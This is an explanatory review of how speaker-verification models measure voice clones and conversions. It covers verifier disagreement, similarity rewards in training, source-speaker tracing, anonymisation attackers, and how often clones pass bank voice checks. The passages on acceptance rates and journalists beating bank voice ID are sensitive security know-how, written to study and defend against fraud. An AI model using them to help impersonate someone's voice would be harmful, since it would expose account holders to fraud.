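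| Recordings compared | Average over six groups | Average without silence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one speaker's recordings | 2.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| A speaker and the person with the nearest syllable rate | 18.4 | 7.7 | 71.9 |
| Two speakers paired at random | 21.5 | 11.6 | 71.4 |

U3D is much larger between different speakers than between recordings of the same speaker, even when the different speakers have matching syllable rates. But silences account for more than half of the average distance between different speakers, so a single U3D figure mostly reflects how people pause. The separate distances are more useful for finding out what a system got wrong.

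The check used only genuine speech read aloud in a neutral style. More than half of the speakers were non-native, which probably made their rhythms easier to tell apart. The check doesn't show how large a distance must be for a listener to notice. U3D also doesn't capture intonation, and neither do most verifiers.

### Different verifiers, different rankings

With noise at 20 dB, one verifier had an EER of 15% and another had 38%. Changing only the verifier could therefore reverse the ranking of two conversion systems whose outputs contain different amounts of noise.

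Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025), in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, compared three versions of one text-to-speech system that differed only in the model used to embed the target's voice: H/ASP (the system's original encoder), ECAPA-TDNN or x-vectors. The targets were 24 people recorded from Czech radio. For each version, the researchers used four embedding models to measure the average cosine distance between synthetic and genuine recordings of the same target, where lower is better. They also asked 23 listeners to rate the similarity of the voices from 0 to 100.

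| Version | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vectors | TitaNet | Resemblyzer | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With H/ASP | .524 | .674 | .438 | .231 | 47.3 |
| With ECAPA-TDNN | .533 | .649 | .494 | .237 | 42.6 |
| With x-vectors | .696 | .681 | .627 | .254 | 41.0 |
| Genuine speech by other people | .814 | .573 | .849 | .346 | – |

Three of the four models ranked the versions in the same order as the listeners, but x-vectors ranked the ECAPA-TDNN version first. The size of the gaps varied more across models than the order did. The version with x-vectors was far behind when measured with ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet, but only slightly behind when measured with x-vectors and Resemblyzer.

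The last row shows a problem with the x-vector column. By that measure, every version's output was further from its target than an average stranger's recording. Listeners put the clones near the middle of the scale, so the voices were probably not that bad. A likelier cause of the large distances is the difference in sound between radio broadcasts and synthetic speech from a system trained on home recordings. X-vectors were also among the models most affected by noise in the 2025 experiments on genuine speech.

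Changing the verifier can also reverse the ranking of systems. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of published and new results that lists two text-to-speech systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, under two verifiers. On Chinese test sentences, MaskGCT scores .774 and F5-TTS .741 with a verifier based on WavLM, but with ERes2Net MaskGCT scores .752 and F5-TTS .794. The order also reverses on English sentences and on a set of difficult Chinese ones.

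The verifier with the lowest verification EER does not necessarily give the most reliable ranking. Chen and colleagues tested four publicly available verifiers with low error rates, and all of them agreed poorly with listeners. It is safer to report results from several verifiers and treat a ranking as firm only where they agree.

Several verifiers may agree on a misleading result if a baseline is missing. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) compares original recordings with clones from three commercial systems. Several of its five embedding models gave larger distances between original and clone for accented speakers, suggesting that the systems cloned them less well. When the researchers subtracted the distance between each speaker's own original recordings, the difference between accented and standard speakers almost vanished under all five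 models, because the accented speakers' original recordings were already less alike.

### Systems that contain a verifier

Many cloning systems contain a model of the same kind as the verifier later used to test them, so a system might score well because its output suits that verifier. The Czech results give little sign of this. The version with x-vectors came last even when tested with x-vectors, and the version with ECAPA-TDNN came second when tested with ECAPA-TDNN. Seed-VC also uses a verifier to represent the target's voice, and it still had low similarity EERs in Mandel and Chazan's tests.

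The connection is closer when the training itself rewards a high score. All three Czech versions used a speaker consistency loss, which penalises the distance between the embeddings of the generated and original speech. Selitskiy and Millard apply a similar penalty to averaged WavLM features, then measure similarity with a verifier built on WavLM. Their one-step system still matched its targets poorly, so the penalty did not guarantee a high score.

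It is also possible to raise the score without any training. Some speech generators make one prediction $v$ using both the text and a sample of the target's voice, and another using the text alone. They can then exaggerate the effect of the voice sample:

$$\hat v=v(\text{text},\text{voice})+\lambda\,\bigl[v(\text{text},\text{voice})-v(\text{text})\bigr]$$

Zheng and Maleki (2025, *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*) applied this to F5-TTS in the later steps of generation. Similarity rose from .675 to .682 on one English test set and from .679 to .690 on another. They didn't run a listening test, so it is unclear whether anyone could hear the difference. Published systems sometimes differ by margins this small, which a setting chosen at generation time can produce.

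### Verifier similarity as a training reward

Since 2025, several groups have trained text-to-speech systems directly on verifier scores with reinforcement learning. The system generates several versions of a sentence, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. The score usually combines similarity to the target with the accuracy of a speech recogniser's transcript, because a system trained on one measure alone tends to get worse on the others.

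| Study | Similarity before and after | Listeners' verdict on the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | .689 to .730 | No listening test |
| Shin and colleagues | Rose (figures not given) | Less natural than before training |
| Wang and colleagues | .777 to .804 | Preferred, including for timbre |
| Cai and colleagues, similarity and accuracy | .639 to .643 | About the same |
| Cai and colleagues, with a realism score added | .643 to .661 | Much better |

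*F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used one verifier, WeSpeaker, for the reward and another, based on WavLM, to measure the result. This is a sensible precaution, because a system could learn to exploit the peculiarities of the verifier used in its training. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) cites that WavLM verifier for both purposes. Because the training aimed to raise the similarity score, a higher score is not independent evidence of a better voice.

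Like Sun's group, Wang and colleagues checked their results with a verifier that played no part in the training, and they also ran a listening test. They trained CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS with rewards for accurate words, estimated sound quality and speaker similarity as scored by ERes2Net. On Chinese sentences, CosyVoice 3's similarity score rose from .830 to .859 with ERes2Net and from .777 to .804 with WavLM, the separate verifier. Ten native speakers of each language compared 30 samples and preferred the trained systems, both overall and for timbre. This is the best evidence that listeners' judgements of similarity can rise with the reward, but the reward for sound quality may have contributed to their preference.

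The clones in that study scored higher than genuine recordings of the same people, which averaged .775 with ERes2Net and .755 with the WavLM verifier. This is probably because a clone copies the particular recording that the verifier compares it with, including the tone of voice and background. Once a clone scores above genuine speech, a further increase in score no longer shows that it is closer to how the person normally sounds.

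In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained their system in two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first, which rewarded similarity and accurate words, barely raised similarity and left listeners' ratings about the same. The second added a model that compares each output with a human recording of the same sentence. Its developers had trained it to lower a recording's score as they shortened the pauses. Similarity then rose further, and so did listeners' ratings. The researchers argue that similarity scores largely fail to measure rhythm and delivery, which is consistent with the findings on what the embeddings contain.

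A badly balanced reward can make synthetic speech worse. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found that training a Korean system for accurate words made its speech monotonous, so they added a similarity reward. Similarity rose, but the system often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, and its character error rate reached 42.63%, compared with 2.90% before any reinforcement learning. Its Elo rating, calculated from listeners' choices of the more natural of two recordings, fell from 1,150 before training to 879 afterwards. Training on listeners' preferences, with 200 pairs of recordings in each round, raised the rating to a peak of 1,190.

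The similarity reward can also discourage expressive speech. A person who is shouting or crying sounds less like a calm recording of them, so a verifier gives the emotional version a lower score. *FlexiVoice* (2026) compares two rewards for a system that has to express a requested emotion in a given voice. A continuous similarity score left the system's performance on emotion unchanged or made it worse. A reward based only on whether a verifier accepted the voice clearly improved it, presumably because the system could vary its delivery without penalty as long as it stayed above the threshold. But the two rewards came from different verifiers, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

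## Verifiers trained to find the source speaker

A voice conversion system has to remove the source speaker's voice as well as add the target's. The similarity EER uses no genuine speech from the source speaker, so a system could do well on it and still leave enough of that speaker's voice in its output for someone to identify them.

Das and colleagues measured removal of the source voice separately in the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020. They set the verifier's threshold on genuine speech, then scored each conversion against genuine speech by its source speaker and counted the share that the verifier rejected. This share, the source miss rate, should be close to 0% if a system leaves the voice unchanged, and is 100% if the verifier never recognises the source.

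In the same-language task, the source miss rate was above 90% for all but three of the 31 systems. The exceptions were T12 (8%), T06 (22%) and T08 (78%). Their similarity EERs were 0.5% or lower, so they had failed to add the target's voice too. By contrast, T14 removed the source's voice without adding the target's, with a source miss rate of 99.5% and a similarity EER of 1%. In the cross-language task, the verifier accepted 98.8% of T11's conversions as the target and 6.3% as the source. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% of the conversions must have passed as both.

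Average similarity scores are less reassuring for some newer systems. In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a verifier based on WavLM to measure the cosine similarity of converted speech to both the source and target speakers. Seed-VC-Small outputs scored .415 against the target and .402 against the source. LSCodec outputs scored .426 and .277, so they kept much less of the source. Yet listeners gave the two systems almost the same rating for similarity to the target, 3.62 and 3.64, so these ratings evidently didn't reflect the difference in how much of the source remained.

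All these verifiers learned from genuine speech only. Training one on conversions changes the results a great deal.

### Training on conversions

Researchers train a source-tracing model much like any other verifier, except that many of the recordings are conversions, each labelled with the person who spoke the original. The network can't succeed by recognising the target voice, so it has to use whatever traces of the source speaker remain after conversion.

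Researchers usually test the model on pairs of conversions to see whether it can detect when both came from the same source speaker. The EER on these pairs can be called a tracing EER. A tracing EER of 50% means the model detects no usable trace of the source, and a low one means the source is still recognisable.

*Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) describes an early attempt, in which a model trained on the output of two conversion methods, AutoVC and AGAIN-VC, had a tracing EER of 28.0% on a third, S2VC. This was 38% lower than the EER of a verifier trained only on genuine speech, which must have been about 45%.

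Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Expose Your Disguise* with a model called TRIDENT. They tested it on 40 speakers and seven conversion methods, and compared each conversion with three genuine recordings of every candidate. Two extra parts help TRIDENT separate the source speaker from everything else in the recording. One learns to recognise the conversion method. The other represents the target speaker, and training pushes the source embedding away from that representation.

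| Model | Genuine speech | FreeVC | Average of seven conversion methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, an ordinary verifier | 4.2% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| TRIDENT without the two extra parts | 2.5% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| TRIDENT | 1.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

The two extra parts account for only 1.4 points of the drop. Nearly all of it comes from training on conversions.

### The Source Speaker Tracing Challenge

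The Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024 was a harder test because it covered more conversion methods. In *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 16 methods to convert audiobook recordings to the voices of people from VoxCeleb. Entrants received training data from eight methods and development data from four others. The remaining four appeared only in the test.

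The organisers split the test pairs equally among the four combinations of same or different source and same or different target, so that a model recognising only the target's voice would do no better than chance. The final score was the mean EER across 16 test sets, one for each method.

The organisers' baseline, trained on all eight training sets, scored 20.6%. By their published figures, it averaged 14.3% on the eight methods it had trained on and 26.9% on the others. The organisers also trained the same kind of model on one method at a time, which shows how poorly tracing can transfer:

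| Training data | Test: AGAIN-VC | Test: FreeVC | Test: kNN-VC | Test: DiffVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIN-VC only | 9.0% | 45.9% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| FreeVC only | 38.2% | 9.6% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| kNN-VC only | 35.6% | 22.9% | 29.3% | 40.7% |
| All eight training methods | 9.8% | 10.6% | 29.3% | 45.4% |

A model trained on AGAIN-VC traced source speakers well in AGAIN-VC speech but was useless on kNN-VC speech. Training on kNN-VC gave mediocre results on kNN-VC but transferred better than training on either of the other two methods. This may be because kNN-VC builds its output from the target's own frames, so little of the source's timbre survives and the model has to learn subtler clues that other methods also leave.

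Every model did poorly at identifying the source speaker in speech converted by DiffVC, which was in none of the training sets. Li and colleagues attribute this to DiffVC's content encoder, which maps speech to an average voice, and its diffusion decoder, which generates speech by removing noise in steps. The decoder can't be the whole explanation, because Diff-HierVC is also a diffusion model and the baseline had an EER of 20.4% on its output without being trained on it.

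Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing*, won with a mean EER of 16.8%. They began with a large network trained on genuine speech and then trained it on conversions. In the last stage, they trained it to place each conversion near a genuine recording of its source speaker and away from recordings of other people, which lowered the mean EER from 18.6% to 16.8%. They also trained on the development data, so the final model's training covered 12 of the 16 conversion methods. Part of their lead over the baseline may come from this extra data. Only four entries beat both of the organisers' own systems.

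### Attackers in voice anonymisation

Researchers in voice anonymisation use the tracing EER as their measure of privacy, so they want it to be high. The figure depends on how much the attacker knows. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020, has used three kinds:

- An ignorant attacker compares the anonymised recording with the speaker's ordinary speech.
- A lazy-informed attacker puts the enrolment recordings through the same anonymisation software first, but uses a verifier trained on original speech.
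- A semi-informed attacker also trains the verifier on speech that the software has anonymised.

The 2020 EERs of 47–58% and 26–37% described earlier were for ignorant and lazy-informed attackers. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 and 2024 rounds used only the semi-informed attacker. In 2024, the attacker anonymised 104,014 recordings by 921 speakers and trained an ECAPA-TDNN verifier on them. According to *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025), the attacker gives every training recording a new, randomly chosen target voice so that the target voice gives no clue to the source speaker.

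kNN-VC did badly against this attacker. Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024*, report an average tracing EER of 7.95% for it, against 5.16% for speech that nobody had anonymised. The conversion had added less than three points to the attacker's error rate. So kNN-VC is good at adding the target's voice, as its similarity EERs showed, but poor at hiding the source speaker from a verifier trained on its output.

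The same team tried several changes that give some idea of what the attacker was using:

| System | Tracing EER | Emotion recognised | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 5.2% | 70% | 1.8% |
| kNN-VC | 8.0% | 57% | 3.2% |
| kNN-VC with random changes of length | 8.1% | 56% | 3.3% |
| The same, with noise added to the speech features | 20.6% | 43% | 11.0% |
| Transcription followed by text-to-speech | 48.3% | 30% | 3.8% |

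Changing the length hardly mattered, so the attacker wasn't relying on a speaker's overall speed. Transcribing the speech and reading the text out in another voice removed nearly everything the attacker could use. It also removed most of the emotion, judged against the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among the test's four emotions. The researchers' explanation is that voice conversion keeps the source speaker's prosody, which both conveys emotion and identifies the speaker.

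They also trained a conversion model to evade a speaker-recognition model that was trained alongside it. This adversarial training gave little protection against a new verifier trained on the finished model's output. The new verifier's EER was 11.6%, compared with 8.5% when the conversion model had no adversarial training.

### When a stronger attacker arrives

Of the 36 systems submitted in 2024, only six reached a tracing EER of 40% or more. One was a mixture by the Johns Hopkins team, which used transcription and text-to-speech for a random 40% of recordings and kNN-VC for the rest, and had an EER of 40.8%. If the attacker had done as well on each kind of recording as it did when trained on that kind alone, the EER would have been about 24% (0.4 × 48.25 + 0.6 × 7.95). Li Xinyuan and colleagues compared the excess to data poisoning, in which bad training examples do disproportionate harm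 to a model. They warned that a better-informed attacker could undo much of the effect.

The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge invited researchers to build stronger attacks on seven anonymisation systems, including this mixture and three others from the top group. The standard attacker has a fixed network and fixed settings, and trains only on the output of the system under attack. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, systems that had scored EERs of 40% or more fell to the category that begins at 20% against the best new attackers. The ranking of the systems also changed. The organisers conclude that some high EERs came from attackers that generalised poorly rather than from strong anonymisation.

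The 2026 round uses a stronger attacker. As before, the attacker anonymises training recordings with the system under test and trains a verifier on them (*Listen to the Features*, 2026), but the verifier is now pretrained on a large amount of converted speech. *LiveAnon* (2026), a study of real-time anonymisation, therefore reports its 2024 and 2026 results separately and treats them as not directly comparable. A lower EER in 2026 than in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that a system has got worse.

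### One system, five error rates

An EER belongs to a pair, a conversion system and the verifier that tries to see through it. Five tracing EERs for kNN-VC make the point:

| Verifier | Tracing EER for kNN-VC |
|---|---|
| Trained on AGAIN-VC conversions | 50.5% |
| Trained on FreeVC conversions | 43.9% |
| Trained on kNN-VC conversions | 29.3% |
| Winner of the 2024 tracing challenge | about 20% |
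| VoicePrivacy attacker trained on kNN-VC output | 8.0% |

The first four verifiers were tested on the same recordings, so the fall from 50.5% to about 20% is due to the verifier alone. The VoicePrivacy test was probably easier. The attacker had several enrolment recordings of each speaker, and the Johns Hopkins team gave kNN-VC at least five minutes of target speech, whereas the tracing challenge used a single recording.

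Judged by the first row alone, kNN-VC appears to remove the source speaker completely. The most informative EER is the lowest one obtained under comparable conditions, and a better verifier may lower it further.

The similarity EER of 37.15% for kNN-VC was likewise measured with one x-vector verifier that had not been trained on converted speech. A published EER is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which verifier they used and what speech it was trained on.

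### What tracing could offer investigators

A tracing model might help police find the person behind a fake call, whereas a detector of synthetic speech can at best tell them that the call was fake. Zhang and colleagues describe one situation in which investigators already have a short list of suspects, for example from phone records or bank transfers, and the model ranks them by similarity to the converted recording. In another, the caller may not be in the database, so investigators need a similarity threshold below which they accept no match. They can store the recovered embedding and compare it with new suspects later.

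With 40 candidates, TRIDENT ranked the right speaker first for 91% of conversions. Zhang and colleagues also tested four of the conversion methods with larger groups. The average for those four was 95% with 40 speakers, 82% with 100 and 70% with 231, although the largest group also included interview recordings, which may be harder than audiobooks.

Searching a large database is much less promising. TRIDENT's EER with 231 speakers was 4.6%. At the threshold that gives this rate, a search of 10,000 voices would wrongly match about 460 people and miss the real caller about one time in 22. Investigators could raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but they would then miss the caller more often. A match might justify looking at someone's phone records, but it would be weak evidence in court.

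Phone lines make tracing harder. When the researchers played conversions through a loudspeaker into an iPhone and sent them over a mobile network, TRIDENT's average EER rose from 4.2% to 10.0%, and it ranked the right person first 79% of the time. It did poorly with one second of speech and began to work at about five. A model trained on English also did noticeably worse on Chinese. But converting a recording twice didn't hide the source speaker. The average EER was only 5.2% when the researchers converted speech first to a random voice and then to the target's.

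The hardest case is a conversion method absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained TRIDENT on five methods and tested it on four others. Its EERs were between 7.4% and 11.7%, compared with 31% to 44% for the ordinary verifier. For one of the four, DDDM-VC, the EER was 7.9%, against 3.0% when its output was in the training data. TRIDENT's EERs on unseen methods are much lower than the baseline's 26.9% in the 2024 challenge, but the tests differ, and the four methods didn't include DiffVC, which nearly defeated that baseline. All the methods in the TRIDENT tests date from 2024 or earlier, so how well it would trace current systems is unknown. The high similarity between Seed-VC-Small's output and its source speakers suggests that some current systems leave plenty of the source voice to detect.

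Knowing which method the caller used would help investigators, because the tracing error varies so much between methods. In the 2024 challenge, one of the organisers' models correctly named the method for 98% of test recordings made with methods it had trained on, and correctly labelled the method as unknown for 91% of recordings made with other methods. An investigator could then be more suspicious of a match when the method is unknown.

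None of this works on text-to-speech cloning, which has no source speaker. For voice conversion, *Who is Speaking Actually?* (2023) proposes making tracing easier by embedding a hidden record of the source speaker's identity in every recording a conversion service produces. The service could then recover the identity even after the recording is compressed. But a fraudster can avoid this by running open-source conversion software on a private computer.

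## Cloned voices against speaker-verification systems

A bank that checks callers by voice only needs to decide whether to let a caller in. In the worked example, a system with a similarity EER of 30% got nine of its ten conversions past a threshold set in advance using genuine speech. Those scores were invented, but the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 measured, for real systems, both the similarity EER and the share of conversions accepted.

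### Acceptance rates in the 2020 challenge

Das and colleagues set their x-vector verifier's threshold at the EER point on genuine speech and kept it there for the conversions. These are eight of the 31 systems in the same-language task:

| System | Similarity EER | Conversions accepted as the target |
|---|---|---|
| T12 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| T26 | 3.6% | 53.0% |
| T17 | 7.5% | 34.3% |
| T18 | 14.0% | 75.3% |
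| T02 | 14.0% | 87.5% |
| T32 | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| T01 | 33.0% | 98.3% |
| T10 | 51.0% | 100.0% |

The verifier accepted 87.5% of T02's conversions and 95% of T32's, despite similarity EERs of 14% and 18%. It also accepted 53% of T26's, although a threshold chosen with those conversions in mind would have had error rates of only 3.6%. A modest similarity EER therefore should not reassure a bank. Acceptance rates were above 90% for 20 of the 31 systems, and 100% for five of those. Only the three systems with a similarity EER of 0.5% or less had acceptance rates that low.

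The similarity EER doesn't determine the acceptance rate. T02 and T18 had the same EER, but their acceptance rates differed by 12 points. T26 had half the EER of T17 but a higher acceptance rate.

The normal model used earlier explains most of the pattern. Suppose that genuine, converted and strangers' recordings all have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. If the threshold lies $h$ standard deviations below the average genuine score, and the average conversion lies $d$ below it, then

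$$\text{acceptance rate}=\Phi(h-d),\qquad d=-2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{similarity EER})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. T02's EER of 14% gives $d=2.16$. With a threshold 3.3 standard deviations below the average genuine score, the formula predicts an acceptance rate of 87%, almost exactly the measured one. The figures for T26, T32 and T01 also fit a threshold between 3.0 and 3.7 standard deviations below.

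At the EER point, $h$ depends only on how well the verifier tells real people apart, since its verification EER is $\Phi(-h)$. The formula then gives these acceptance rates:

| Similarity EER | Verification EER of 5% | Verification EER of 1% | Verification EER of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 15% | 33% | 60% | 85% |
| 30% | 72% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

At any given similarity EER, a verifier that is better at telling people apart accepts more conversions. It separates genuine speakers so widely that its threshold can be far below their usual scores, and conversions score in between. Switching to a better verifier doesn't necessarily let more conversions through, because it may also give the same conversions a lower similarity EER.

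In the cross-language task, only ten of 28 systems had acceptance rates above 90%. T28 had a similarity EER of 18.8%, close to T32's in the same-language task, but an acceptance rate of 48.2%. In this task, the formula puts the threshold only about two standard deviations below the average genuine score, which suggests that the verifier was less accurate at telling the genuine speakers apart.

### A threshold of one false acceptance in 10,000

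A bank would probably choose a stricter threshold than the EER point. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, by researchers in Hong Kong and at the Chinese bank WeBank, used a threshold meant to accept a stranger only once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers trained three open-source cloning systems, two for text-to-speech and one for voice conversion (RVC), on 20 minutes of Mandarin speech from each of 25 men and 25 women.

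| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | .679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | .598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | .558 |

Even RVC's clones passed at more than 4,000 times the rate the threshold allows for strangers. According to the researchers, two genuine recordings of one person usually have a similarity score of .6 to .8, so the average Bert-VITS2 clone scored within the genuine range. Raising the threshold enough to stop most of these clones would probably turn away many real customers.

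The abstract refers to "commercial speaker verification systems", but the researchers tested a single ECAPA-TDNN model that they trained on VoxCeleb. Commercial products usually process the scores further, and some add an anti-spoofing detector, so the acceptance rates may not apply to a bank's telephone line.

The 0.01% figure is also uncertain. The researchers tuned the threshold on a development set, and the only one they describe has ten speakers. Ten speakers make only 45 different pairs, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000 reliably. The researchers don't report the share of genuine speakers that the threshold rejects, so it is hard to tell whether a bank could use it. Even so, these problems can't explain an acceptance rate as high as 43% to 83%. The study also tested detectors on the same clones, and the detectors failed in a different way.

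### Matching clones to voice actors

Unlike a bank, a voice actor whose voice someone has cloned wants a verifier to accept the clone as the actor's voice, because the match could help prove the copying. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* tests the simplest method, in which software compares a suspect recording with every actor on file and names the closest one if the score reaches a threshold.

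The study collected about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese voice actors and enrolled roughly 1,100 of them, with an average of eight genuine segments each. It set the threshold at the EER point on genuine speech. It then cloned the voices of 120 enrolled actors with Seed-VC, 120 with Irodori-TTS, a Japanese text-to-speech system, and 40 with versions of GPT-SoVITS. Two ECAPA-TDNN embedding models scored the clones, one trained on VoxCeleb and the other on Japanese voice actors.

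| Clones made with | General model: target recognised | General model: wrong actor named | Voice-actor model: target recognised | Voice-actor model: wrong actor named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC | 68.2% | 19.0% | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Irodori-TTS | 51.0% | 17.6% | 67.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS v2ProPlus | 46.2% | 17.5% | 55.8% | 5.0% |

"Target recognised" means the clone's score against the actor it copies reached the threshold. "Wrong actor named" means the clone scored highest against a different actor and that score also reached the threshold, so one clone can count in both columns.

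Changing the general model's threshold cannot fix both wrong matches and missed targets. A threshold strict enough that genuine speech causes a false match only about 1% of the time cut the share of Seed-VC clones matched to the wrong actor from 19.0% to 0.3%, but the model then recognised the target in only 14.2% of the clones. At an equally strict threshold, the voice-actor model recognised the target in 57.1% of the clones and matched none to the wrong actor.

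For a bank, the "target recognised" columns show how often a clone would be accepted. The better model accepted more clones than the general model at every threshold the study compared. The absolute rates may overstate how often a typical attack would succeed, because the recordings used for cloning overlap with those used for enrolment.

The study also cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not enrolled, so any match was false. With the general model, 54.4% of the Seed-VC clones and 46.4% of the Irodori-TTS clones matched an enrolled actor. Cloning did not cause these false matches, since 48.9% of the freelancers' genuine recordings also matched one. With the voice-actor model, the rates fell to 13.6% for Seed-VC clones, 17.9% for Irodori-TTS clones and 17.5% for genuine recordings.

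The general model rarely made an error on a single comparison. On average, it matched a freelancer's genuine recording to about four of the 1,100 enrolled actors, or 0.35%. But a search makes 1,100 comparisons, and one false match is enough to name the wrong actor's voice as the one copied. Voice actors are also unusually hard to tell apart, mostly because each performs in many styles. Even the best combination of models matched 2.6% of genuine segments to the wrong actor, and 13.0% when the correct match had to come from a different recording.

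Speaker-verification models can also match a voice that copies nobody to a real actor. The study generated 60 fictitious voices from written descriptions. The general model matched 16.7% of them to someone on file, and the voice-actor model matched 11.7%. The two models never flagged the same voice, which suggests the matches were coincidence rather than copying. An actor could still use the score as evidence in a claim against a company that designed the voice in good faith.

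Clones of enrolled actors scored too low partly because the embeddings of synthetic speech differ systematically from those of real speech. A simple classifier trained on the general model's embeddings separated real from cloned recordings with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing cosine scores with a threshold doesn't use this evidence of synthesis. Passing genuine recordings through Seed-VC's vocoder without changing the voice produced audio that a classifier could separate from the originals with only 58% to 62% accuracy, so the vocoder explains little of the difference.

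The study recommends running an anti-spoofing detector first and then a model trained on similar voices, with a separate threshold for each actor. The system should also be able to withhold an answer and pass the case to a person. Even then, according to the study, the result is suitable for finding possible copies, not for acting against anyone automatically.

### Journalists' tests of voice checks in service

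Journalists have shown that clones can pass voice checks that customers use. All the cases here involve people testing their own accounts.

In February 2023, a *Vice* reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice, according to *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023), a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A *Guardian* journalist later did the same with Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 523* records that this also required the journalist's customer reference number.

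The BBC's Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to test the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. She reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that the clone passed both, and passed again when she repeated the test at home. She called from her registered phone number each time, so a criminal would have needed her phone as well. Devlin (2024) covered the investigation in November 2024 in *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*.

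These tests show that the systems can accept a clone, but not how often they do. The three journalists made only a handful of calls, too few to estimate an acceptance rate, and tests in which the system rejected the clone are less likely to be reported. Each journalist also had a genuine customer's phone, reference number or account details, some of which an outsider would have to steal.

Passing a voice check can be useful to a criminal even if the bank asks for more proof before a payment. Vahl notes that account information is valuable in itself, and describes a woman who believed that a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions. Halifax's customer page, *Voice ID*, lists services that callers can use after a voice check, including transferring money, paying bills, ordering a replacement card and changing a security number. It doesn't specify whether any of these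 need a further check.

Santander told the BBC that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID, and both banks said voice ID was more secure than asking customers for information they know. That may be true even if cloned voices can pass the check, because criminals can steal or buy the answers to security questions.

Finextra's *HSBC's Voice ID prevents £249 million of attempted fraud* gives the strongest figures in favour of speaker verification. HSBC estimated that its system had prevented almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, and telephone banking fraud had fallen by more than 50%. The bank's estimate counts attempts that the system stopped, but it doesn't show how many of those callers used a clone or how many clones got through.

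### Reported fraud

The large frauds that the press has linked to AI voices deceived people rather than speaker-verification systems. One was the Fideuram theft, which *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) also attributes to AI impersonation. In another, in 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

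Criminals have also used cloned voices to fake ordinary customers' agreement to payments, according to Friends Against Scams, a British campaign run by the National Trading Standards Scams Team. The team has seen callers pose as survey researchers to collect personal details and record people's voices. The campaign warns that a clone could pass a bank's voice check, but describes no case of this.

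None of these reports documents a criminal using a clone of a customer's voice to pass an automated voice check. This is weak evidence of safety, because a clone that passes looks like an ordinary call in the bank's records. A customer who later complained would have to show that someone else had made the call, even though the bank's system had identified the caller as the customer.

### What banks and governments have done since

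Voice checks drew scrutiny soon after the first tests. ABA Banking Journal (2024), an American trade publication, reported that voice had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics and that US senators had asked leading banks how they planned to counter cloned voices. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later said at an event hosted by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision that AI had defeated voice checks.

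Most of the organisations journalists tested have nevertheless kept their systems. In August 2026, Halifax was still inviting customers to enrol and telling them that nobody else could use Voice ID on their behalf, because every voice is unique. On the same web page, it advised customers who use a speech synthesiser against Voice ID, since some of these machines have the same voice. Santander was still promoting Voice ID on its *Telephone Banking* page in August 2025, nine months after the BBC's test.

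Australia's government has kept voiceprints too. The Australian Taxation Office's *Privacy notice* (2026), published in January, covers callers who enrol or verify a voiceprint. At Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, callers with a voiceprint no longer need a PIN or answers to security questions, according to a page by the Australian Government Architecture. Because the voiceprint replaces those checks, a cloned voice that passed verification would not face them.

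Other banks have adopted or extended the technology. In 2024, Bank of Ireland announced an investment of more than €34 million in telephone and customer systems, which it expected to reduce fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. According to its *Voice ID* page in July 2026, Ulster Bank can recognise customers while they talk to staff, without a set phrase.

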